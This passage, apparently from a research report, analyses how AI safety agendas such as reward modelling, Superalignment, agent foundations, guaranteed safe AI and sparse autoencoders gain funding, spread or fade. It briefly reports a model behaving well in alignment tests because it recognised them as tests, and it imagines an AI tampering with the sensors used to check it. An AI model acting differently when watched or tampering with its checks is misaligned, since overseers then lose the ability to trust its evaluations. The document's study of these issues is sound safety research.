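Open Philanthropy announced a $40 million call for technical AI safety research in 2025, before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. The call listed 21 research areas, including several kinds of interpretability. A call this broad lets researchers stay closer to what they already do, so it probably leads fewer people to change topics per dollar than a narrow one. It also makes the records harder to read, because they may list an interpretability grant as general technical safety. The genealogy dataset does not include how much of the announced $40 million went to each area.

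### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on, using calls for proposals at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but some compete for money that the agency has reserved for a subject it chose. Comparing who enters which competition shows how far scientists will shift their research for more money.

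Myers measured the distance between a scientist's past papers and a proposed project with a formula that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles:

similarity of a and b = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

Here w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a. It rises with how often the topic appears in the document and falls with how common the topic is everywhere. Two papers that both discuss the Zika virus at length therefore count as more similar than two that both mention cells.

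The main finding is that a move of one standard deviation on this scale is worth as much to scientists as a fourfold change in expected funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of such a move at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in that species, would be one standard deviation further away. Most outsiders would say the virologist had not changed topic.

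The pattern also appears in who applies. Across 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a targeted call, the average chance of applying was about 5 in 10,000. In a version of the model that allows for expected competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity between scientist and call raised that chance by about 18 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

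At Myers's price, the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $34 million) would move 34 scientists by one standard deviation for one year. That number is probably too low for alignment. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who moves from ordinary machine learning to interpretability can keep using the same computers and much of the same software. They still have to learn a new literature and may lose standing in their old field.

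The price may overstate the cost of switching, even in medicine. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which tend to be in areas scientists like less, so part of the extra money could be compensation for an unpopular subject rather than for the effort of switching. On the other hand, Myers found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to make up for the extra cost.

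A Swedish study raises doubts about whether winning a grant does much to change what scientists work on. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) followed applicants to 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018. They compared the text of each call with what scientists published before and afterwards, and matched the applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but the difference in speed between winners and losers was not statistically significant.

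Mancuso and Broström had expected applying to have some effect by itself, because writing a proposal gives people new ideas and contacts, and they may pursue the project with other funding. If this holds for alignment, the Alignment Project's 740 or so unsuccessful applicants could matter more to the field's growth than its 60 winners. Another explanation is that people apply when they are already moving toward a topic. Matching scientists on past work can't rule this out, since two with similar publications may have different plans.

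The lack of any extra shift in topic among winners was especially clear for men and for junior researchers, which counts against the assumption that funding changes a young scientist's topic more easily. When winners do shift, the change may not last. Mancuso and Broström note that winners in Myers's data at first published close to the subject of the call, then drifted away again within a few years.

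All of these calls were for working scientists. A doctoral fellowship goes to someone who does not yet have a topic to give up, so changing what that person works on may cost much less. Myers's estimate is therefore a better guide to the Alignment Project than to the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowships.

### What the dates support

In the best-documented cases, an agenda's founders had funding before the agenda had a name or many followers, and the money was usually not for that agenda in particular. The funders were OpenAI for Circuits, DARPA for the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and, for the monitorability paper, the companies that employed many of its authors. Money reserved for an agenda tends to come after its founding paper but sometimes before most of its followers, as with cooperative AI.

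AI control is the best candidate for an agenda that money produced, but the funders began backing Redwood Research before it had found that agenda. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million in 2022. The genealogy's compiler assigns these grants to AI control, and the number of papers on the subject rose only later. However, Redwood set out its control agenda in 2023, so a grant from 2021 can't have been a response to it. If Redwood had chosen a different subject, the compiler would presumably have assigned the same money to that one.

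The evidence doesn't show how large any of these agendas would be without the money. The genealogy dataset can't link grants to the papers their recipients later wrote. Cooperative AI might have grown just as fast on company salaries and university posts, as interpretability did, or it might have ended with the 2020 workshop. It would be useful to compare it with an agenda that had a similar founding paper and no endowment, but if such an agenda failed early, it would have left few papers and no foundation to keep its records.

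## Why do some agendas fade or get absorbed?

Most known histories are of agendas that succeeded, and successes alone can't show what drives uptake. Suppose 100 new agendas appear, 80 of them with a position paper by well-known authors, and 20 of the 100 win a large following. If the papers make no difference, about 16 of the 20 successes will still have one. Someone who studies only the successes will see that 80% had such a paper and may conclude that these papers attract followers. They would see the mistake only by looking at the 80 failures, about 64 of which also had one.

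This section roughly compares five agendas that ended, shrank or changed hands. Reward modelling trains a model to predict which outputs people prefer. Superalignment was OpenAI's programme for aligning AI smarter than people. Agent foundations was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and later at a conference called ILIAD. Guaranteed safe AI aims for systems that come with a mathematical argument for their safety. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into readable features.

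| Agenda | Founding text | Meetings | Benchmark | Money | Lab use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | 2018 agenda | Workshops on preference learning | Several | Company budgets | Nearly every chatbot |
| Superalignment | 2023 company announcement | No series of its own | None of its own | A promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power | OpenAI |
| Agent foundations | 2014 agenda | MIRI's workshops, then ILIAD | None | MIRI's donors | None known |
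| Guaranteed safe AI | 2024 position paper | A topic at wider workshops | None shared | £59 million from ARIA | None known |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 papers | Interpretability workshops | Yes | Company budgets | Google DeepMind, Anthropic |

All five agendas had a founding text and serious backing, so these aren't enough to keep an agenda growing, though they may be necessary. Sparse autoencoders had everything listed in the table, but one of the leading teams still moved away from them. The comparison is biased because it includes only famous agendas and leaves out ideas that nobody took up.

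An agenda can shrink because its results disappoint, its host organisation drops it, its work continues under another name, or changes in AI make its question seem less pressing. These causes often occur together.

### Reward modelling became routine

In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind presented reward modelling as a research agenda. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers output a to output b is

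P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If *a* scores one point more than *b*, the reward model predicts that people will choose *a* about 73% of the time. Developers then train the system to earn high scores, so they don't have to write a reward formula by hand.

Companies adopted RLHF so widely that it stopped looking like a safety proposal. It is now part of iterative alignment, which Arb Research describes as "funded by most of the industry". An engineer who improves a reward model is probably trying to improve a product and has little reason to call the work safety research.

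The evidence for this absorption is indirect, since nobody seems to have counted how often safety researchers discussed reward modelling before and after companies took it up. Safety researchers haven't dropped the subject entirely, and some of their work still addresses doubts about the technique. Arb Research's 2025 list has separate entries for how an assistant should learn people's preferences when it can observe them only partly, and for how to stop agents from exploiting badly specified rewards.

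Half of the 2018 agenda also became part of other research. Leike and colleagues had asked how people could judge work too complex for them to check. They proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses reward modelling to train assistants that help people judge the work. To evaluate a novel, for example, a person might use one assistant that summarises the plot and another that looks for contradictions. Companies didn't need this to launch a chatbot, and researchers now mostly discuss the problem under the name scalable oversight.

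### Superalignment lost its host

Leike later moved to OpenAI and took up the harder problem of aligning systems smarter than people. In July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, launched Superalignment, which had four years to solve it. They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. According to MIRI's newsletter, Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and named eight more researchers who left in the following months, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

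Poor results are an unlikely reason for the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because it had used only ten months of its four years. A dispute over priorities is a more likely reason, but most of the evidence for it comes from people who left. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, which would make this a case of absorption. In late 2025 Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI, but outsiders can't easily check whether the work continued, since researchers inside a company can continue a project without giving it a public name.

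The Superalignment team's research questions are easier to trace than the team itself. Arb Research lists Leike among Anthropic's safety researchers, and Anthropic's list of open problems has a heading for scalable oversight. Work on automating alignment research has also continued, including 2026 experiments in which AI agents tried to fix alignment failures. Some of the team's interpretability work came out after the team disbanded, including a paper on scaling up sparse autoencoders that appeared at ICLR in 2025. Sutskever, Leike and Jeffrey Wu, one of the researchers Fortune names, co-wrote it with others, including Leo Gao, who was still at OpenAI that year. A Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment" also uses the team's name.

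Several of Superalignment's questions were older than the programme, so it is too simple to say that other organisations absorbed them. Amodei and colleagues, for example, had named scalable oversight in 2016. OpenAI had put existing lines of work under one budget, and when that arrangement ended, people continued them separately.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

Researchers in agent foundations had fewer places to work. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published the founding agenda in 2014, which aimed to work out what a reliable agent would be like in principle. For instance, an agent with limited time has to act on mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved or refuted, but ordinary probability theory assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. MIRI's researchers proposed a solution in 2016. It was a theoretical advance, but it needs far too much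 computation to run in practice, so no company had an obvious use for it.

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the institute began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new set of engineering-heavy projects, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer effort had "largely failed". MIRI did not try to expand its Agent Foundations team in 2021 or 2022, so the agenda had stopped growing there well before it and MIRI parted.

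In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. Not all of its staff agreed. In a note to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength and that experience with agent foundations could help produce theory for safety standards, which might have given the agenda a new use at MIRI.

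The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. They praised the team's work but said that, as AI advanced, Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

MIRI's statements combine two causes, slow results and a change in AI, without separating them. If systems like GPT-4 had arrived ten years later, the same results might have been good enough to keep the team. One reader of the newsletter asked for a post-mortem on the research, which would have helped separate the two causes.

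The effect of losing a host is clearer. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision about the team's future, and then on job and grant applications. Another commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the split but changed their mind after talking to the team, because independence would let it raise money and choose its own questions. At that point the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda.

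ILIAD, a new five-day conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, began in Berkeley on 28 August 2024. Applications closed on 30 June, so the organisers must have planned it before the MIRI team left. At least three of the eleven announced speakers were known for agent foundations: Scott Garrabrant of the MIRI team, Vanessa Kosoy, and John Wentworth, who blames the field's neglect of hard problems on who stays in it. Others worked on singular learning theory, which applies geometry to how neural networks learn, or on computational mechanics, which comes from physics.

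ILIAD's organisers planned for more than 100 people in 2024 and again at the second meeting in 2025. For August 2026, ILIAD's *Announcing* post set a target of 150 to 200 and offered free tickets, with travel support for those who needed it. These are planned numbers, not attendance figures. The announced topics had also widened to include scalable oversight and safety by debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, so a larger conference would not necessarily mean more people working on agent foundations.

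Iliad, which organises the conference, calls itself an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. In 2026 it offered courses of three or four weeks and a three-month research fellowship, and it chose applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. Mathematicians who enter the field this way will meet agent foundations as one subject among several. The agenda has thus been partly absorbed into a broader programme, which may explain why the institution around it can grow while its output at the main conferences stays at a handful of papers a year.

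### A cancelled grant for guaranteed safe AI

MIRI gave up on agent foundations because it expected powerful AI before the theory was ready. The British research agency ARIA stopped part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected AI companies to produce the missing capabilities anyway.

The programme belongs to guaranteed safe AI, an agenda that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out in a position paper in May 2024. They asked for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the risk that it doesn't. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would cover power lines and demand, and the specification might limit the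 yearly chance of a blackout.

The agenda got attention quickly. Two months after the paper appeared, it was on the schedule of a FAR.AI workshop with 129 participants, where Russell was an invited speaker (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). It had funding even earlier, since ARIA had published its programme's thesis at the start of the year, with Dalrymple as programme director.

Critics doubted that anyone could build the ambitious version and thought that the versions people could build left out the hard part. A proof about a world model offers no protection if the model is wrong. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has equations for how a lonely teenager will respond to a chatbot's advice. Better automated provers don't answer this objection, because they don't make the world model more accurate. ARIA's plan partly avoided the problem by staying with narrow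 uses. *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes a general method for building specialised tools to run particular physical or software systems, with numerical guarantees. But success on grids or factories would be little evidence that the approach could work for a general-purpose assistant.

ARIA had divided the programme into three technical areas. The first builds the mathematical languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second, TA2, was to develop the machine learning that would let AI do this writing, and the third applies the results. TA2's main award was to be a single £18 million grant, about 30% of the programme's funding, for a new organisation that would work throughout 2026 and 2027.

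ARIA never made the award. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because, based on the trend across the last four or five frontier models, he expected many of the capabilities it would develop "to come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked whether they should stop immediately.

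Of the five cases, this one has the clearest evidence that a change in AI caused the cut, because the person responsible said so at the time. Even so, the prediction that nobody would win doesn't rule out that the applications were also weaker than he had hoped. The change in AI made one expensive part of the work look redundant, but it did not make the agenda's central question less relevant.

The rest of the programme continued, and by 2026 ARIA had expanded the first technical area and shifted the third toward cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, replaced Dalrymple as director and wrote a revised programme thesis. Cybersecurity probably suits the method better than most subjects, because a program's code already defines much of what the program can do, so a world model relies less on guesswork. But it is a narrower test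 of the overall agenda than the one ARIA began with.

### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the best case for studying poor results, because several groups measured them. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, x, and a single number in the list usually takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder turns x into an even longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from z. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training in one standard form minimises

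loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry, called a feature, will stand for one concept. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it until its chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on the team reported a test of whether it helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the detectors on other datasets with jailbreaks they had left out of the training data.

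The simple detector was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x. The alternative used only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team expected the alternative to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it had fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector with one feature couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

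The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment" and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It said this result alone would not have been enough, and cited negative results from other projects. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that sparse autoencoders had no advantage over simple methods across 113 classification tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of its five authors, also signed the DeepMind post, so the two results are less independent than they look. A separate group, Wu and colleagues, tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did.

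Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the detection test could not support the team's conclusion. Even a perfect autoencoder, with a clean feature for every concept in the model, might not produce a detector that generalises better than a linear probe. He thought the result was evidence against the idea that detectors generalise better when they rely on only a few understandable concepts, and so against interpretability more generally, not against autoencoders in particular. A member of the team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good one about the single experiment, but it is weaker against the team's broader argument that a major advance ought to have produced some clear practical wins by then.

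Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the evidence in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argued that the failures came from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as finding every text that mentions dogs. Sparse autoencoders start at a disadvantage on these tasks because their reconstruction contains less information than the original input. The successes came from searches for concepts nobody had specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. This distinction is plausible, but they drew it after seeing the results, and Movva had led the work behind one of their two main successes. DeepMind's team had already named generating hypotheses as a promising use, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much effort that use deserves.

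Existing measures of quality can't settle this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had part of the system fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Researchers had been using such scores to compare methods, and sparse autoencoders had their own benchmark, SAEBench, but none of this had shown that a partly random autoencoder would do nearly as well.

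In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader shift from complete reverse-engineering to whatever methods solve a given safety problem. The team regretted judging its sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's internal activations, and said it had learned far more from practical tasks. It cited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers reduced that awareness by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective pattern came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

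By then, changes in AI had also given the team a reason to change direction. Most interpretability techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought, and newer models show more behaviour worth studying directly. These changes seem to have been a secondary reason for moving away from sparse autoencoders, since the team had already lowered their priority in the March post based on test results.

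The retreat was also only partial. Later that December Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for other researchers. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company used features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" to examine the model. A month after that model's release, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that describes internal activity in words, partly because the output of sparse autoencoders is hard to read. If tools like this replace sparse autoencoders, the method will have fallen out of use, but the question it addressed will remain near the centre of interpretability. In October researchers were still proposing other ways to find the same kind of features, as in *Beyond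 SAEs* (2026).

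## Does the process favour tractable problems over important ones?

Sparse autoencoders became the most popular method in interpretability before researchers had done much to test whether they helped with practical safety tasks. John Wentworth thinks most alignment research has grown in a similar way. In his December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. He argues that the ideas that spread concern problems that are easy to work on, and that few people work on the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

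In the post, Wentworth concentrates on how the field could have ended up streetlighting, or working on tractable problems instead of important ones. He links to other posts to support the claim that it has, and doesn't try to prove it himself. So he could be right about how people come to choose their work even if he is wrong about which problems matter.

### How easy problems could win

Most of Wentworth's explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when nobody can check its answers. Bob works on safety by debate. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob has some small results, so he continues and his funders keep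 paying him. Nobody has to be foolish or dishonest for this to happen. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer.

AI companies may also pick the theories that suit them. Wentworth describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is so hard that it rules out racing. Another holds a view that someone could loosely interpret as permitting the race. The chief executive adopts the permissive view, and the company's staff hear an even more permissive version.

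Transformer found some support for a milder claim, that companies influence what their researchers choose to study. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. People who expected the company to refuse permission to publish were less willing to start a project. This is one anonymous account of one company. OpenAI did publish the inconvenient finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, although it still released the model.

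Wentworth also thinks individuals turn away from hard problems. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, is reading about ELK when she realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. The worst failures would then look like successes, and trial and error would stop working. She wonders briefly whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Later she tells herself that the easier work is a useful step, or that future AI systems will do the rest.

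This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because Wentworth offers no way to tell the people who use those reasons as excuses from the people who are right. He also expects anyone who loses one rationalisation to find another, so any defence of easier work can look like evidence for his view.

### The selection step in numbers

Suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. In each round of funding, 60% of the people on the easy problem and 10% of those on the hard problem have something to show, and only they continue. After n rounds, the numbers left are

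easy problem: 100 × 0.6ⁿ

hard problem: 100 × 0.1ⁿ

After one round, 60 people remain on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. Someone who first looked at the field after two rounds would see 36 people on the easy problem and one on the hard one, although equal numbers had originally chosen each.

This calculation leaves out the importance of the problems, so the headcount is 36 to 1 however important each one is. A newcomer choosing between them also needs to know how much a result on each is worth. If a result is worth v on the easy problem and V on the hard one, one person's work for one round is worth an average of 0.6v on the easy problem and 0.1V on the hard one. The hard problem is the better choice only if V is more than six times v. If V is five times v, the field is right to lean toward the easy problem, but if V is 50 times v, the field is making a serious mistake.

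The threshold rises if results take longer. If a useful result on either problem takes two successful rounds, the hard problem has to be worth more than 36 times as much. This probably wouldn't trouble Wentworth, because he thinks Bob's work makes no progress on any likely bottleneck, which puts v close to zero. His conclusion therefore depends on the value of the easier work, which the selection step does not determine.

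The illustration also assumes that success in each round depends on luck. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 people on the hard problem have the right background and always make progress, while the other 90 never do. The same ten people then remain after every round. If 60 people on the easy problem are equally reliable, the imbalance stays at 6 to 1 instead of growing. This is closer to Wentworth's own view. He says that some people, most notably physicists, do see ways into the hard problems, and he wants the field to recruit more of them.

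### Objections from readers

About a year later, one reader gave the post a negative score in a review and wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". The sixfold threshold shows how this can be true. A researcher with only one career should consider the chance of making progress as well as the value of success. The reader accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

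The same reader repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. This fairly answers a complaint about the average paper. It is less reassuring if funding decisions also push out those few people, as they do in the version of the illustration where success is a matter of luck.

Readers also dispute what Wentworth says about recruits. He blames the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He says the clubs bring in fairly ordinary science undergraduates, while the hard problems need roughly the skill of a physics PhD. The critical reader replied that he is wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Neither gives figures. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose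 about twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. This casts doubt on Wentworth's claim that recruits are ordinary, at least for MATS. But a selective programme can still favour the wrong traits, for instance by preferring applicants who seem likely to finish a project in a few months.

Another reviewer, who liked the post, questioned whether alignment is a field for solving one given problem. In the reviewer's view, people with good judgement can do great work by following their curiosity, and it is a mistake to treat all work outside that problem as a distraction.

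### Soares and the problem nobody attacks

Nate Soares of MIRI had made a related complaint in July 2022, in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. Soares expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point extend rapidly to many new areas, while the good behaviour it had learned in training would not. He called this the sharp left turn. He compared it to the way evolution shaped people to have descendants, but they became clever enough to invent birth control.

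Soares considered whether each plan he knew of would solve the problem of the "sharp left turn" if it worked as well as its supporters hoped. He thought most would not. Training a system to be truthful, for example, would help only if truthfulness were more likely than other good traits to survive the turn, and he had seen no argument that it was. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" because he thought the problem was "normally hard" and very little effort was going into it.

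He made an exception for interpretability. He endorsed it and thought it was getting the effort it deserved, although he worried that its researchers were aiming at lower and more achievable targets. So even a severe critic of the field didn't think an agenda's popularity proved that researchers were choosing tractable problems over important ones.

The two critics also disagree about where the hard problem is. Wentworth uses ELK as his example of a hard problem that people abandon, while Soares lists a plan for solving ELK among those that assume the hard problem away. They could both be right, because a plan can avoid the difficult part of the problem it addresses. But Soares also praised Wentworth's research on whether very different minds form the same concepts for addressing the real problem, but said he didn't believe its main hypothesis. So a funder who wanted to support important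 problems could not simply ask people like these for a list.

Soares printed some real replies alongside the imaginary dialogues in his post. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were working on image classifiers that detect when their training data has more than one possible meaning. If every smiling face in the training set comes with matching text, the data don't show whether the label refers to the face or the text. When the classifier later receives a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, it should refer the image to a person. Gorman argued that people need the foundations of alignment before they build human-level AI, so researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can start on today. Armstrong said that they had gone as far as they could with philosophy and mathematics for the time being, and that experiments were already improving their theory.

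Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, thought making a classifier cautious and making a highly capable system safe were different problems, like building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Soares was slightly more favourable, and thought asking about ambiguous data was worth implementing but revealed little about how to point a far more capable system at any goal at all.

The disagreement is about whether solutions to a small version of a problem carry over to the large one. More experiments on the small version can't settle it for Soares, because he expects the trouble to start only after a threshold, without much more warning than researchers already have. His position is consistent, but it leaves people working on the hard problem with little feedback and their funders with few ways to tell a good long project from a bad one.

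His proposed remedy is easier to accept than his diagnosis. Soares said that if 200 people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas, each as doubtful as Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were good. If each agenda had a 2% chance of success and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Such a field would look very inefficient to the people working in it, since about 98 of the agendas would fail. People would also need some reason to spread out.

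### When ambition spreads researchers out

Philosophers of science have asked whether ambition could supply that reason. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the prestige, and later discoverers get little or none. According to *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022), Michael Strevens followed Philip Kitcher in defending this rule as a way to divide scientific work efficiently.

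A small example gives the idea. Twelve researchers face one problem with two possible approaches, which have a 60% and a 30% chance of working as long as somebody tries them. If each researcher simply picks the approach most likely to work, all twelve choose the same one, and the chance of a solution is 60%. Now suppose that they want credit, that each successful approach earns one unit of it, and that everyone using the approach is equally likely to get it. With a people on the better approach and b on the other, the expected credit is

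0.6/a and 0.3/b

These are equal when a is 8 and b is 4, so nobody gains by switching. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is now 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. The ambitious researchers do better as a group than those who each chose the likeliest approach.

This result depends on what earns credit. In the selection example, people have a 60% chance of visible output on the easy problem and a 10% chance on the hard one. If 21 researchers choose between these problems and any output earns the same credit, 18 end up on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one. If a result on the hard problem is worth twelve times as much and earns twelve times the credit, the split becomes 7 and 14. A field that rewards publications will get something like the first split. It is hard to see how it would get the second, because nobody knows how to award credit for preventing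 a disaster.

The models are also fragile. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon got quite different behaviour when they slightly weakened two of the models' key assumptions. In these models, researchers know how many people are working on each approach and how likely it is to succeed. In alignment, the headcounts are rough guesses, and nobody knows the chance that ELK has a solution.

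*Novelty versus Replicability* adds that the defence of the priority rule assumes that findings replicate. If many don't, the rule rewards people for being first to report false findings. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* raises a related worry, that people who want glory more than truth may fabricate results, and quotes Kitcher's suggestion that even fraud may sometimes play a constructive role. Interpretability has a milder version of the problem, since researchers spent years comparing sparse autoencoders using metrics on which partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well.

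### Do-able problems in cancer research

Cancer research in the 1980s shows what can happen when scientists have to produce results quickly. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) examines why scientists who had worked for years on other approaches switched to studying oncogenes, normal genes that can change and cause cancer. Fujimura interviewed scientists and observed laboratories while the field was making this switch.

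She answered that oncogene researchers offered their colleagues "doable" problems. A scientist could investigate them with existing techniques, in a laboratory that already had the equipment or could get it cheaply, and produce results that would satisfy funders, journals and employers. Researchers used the theory to choose which genes to study, and standard methods to manipulate the DNA. By 1982 they could follow recipes from a laboratory manual and order DNA probes by post from a national supplier. One group had given the supplier its stocks after receiving so many requests that a technician spent all day making probes.

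Funding quickly followed. The NIH listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may have been existing work under a new label, because the NIH had no category for oncogenes before 1983. But its overall support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

Some of Fujimura's interviews closely resemble what Wentworth's post describes. A senior investigator described a new assistant professor who needs data fast to win a first grant and so avoids "the fundamental problems that are very difficult". A graduate student in immunology moved to oncogenes after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others already had.

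Interpretability has many of the same features. The ready-made sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released saved other researchers a great deal of work, much as the postal probes had. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who joke about why everyone wants to join: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Both explanations could be true, since a funder's enthusiasm helps make a problem doable.

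However, the oncogene case is poor evidence that doable problems are unimportant. Before the new methods arrived, nobody could test theories of human cancer at the level of genes. Treatments aimed at oncogenes eventually followed, such as the breast cancer drug trastuzumab in 1998. Fujimura finished collecting data in 1986 and couldn't have known this. She also couldn't know what the field lost by cutting other work. The National Cancer Institute had reduced spending on chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years, and its director said that some of it was no longer needed.

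Her study also suggests that people can make a hard problem doable. Scientists took up the genes once somebody had built the tools to study them. If that applies to alignment, building a test environment for ELK or a standard way to check its solutions might attract more people than telling them to be braver. This works only if the simplified problem still contains the hard part, which is what Soares and Armstrong were arguing about.

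### What experts rate as important

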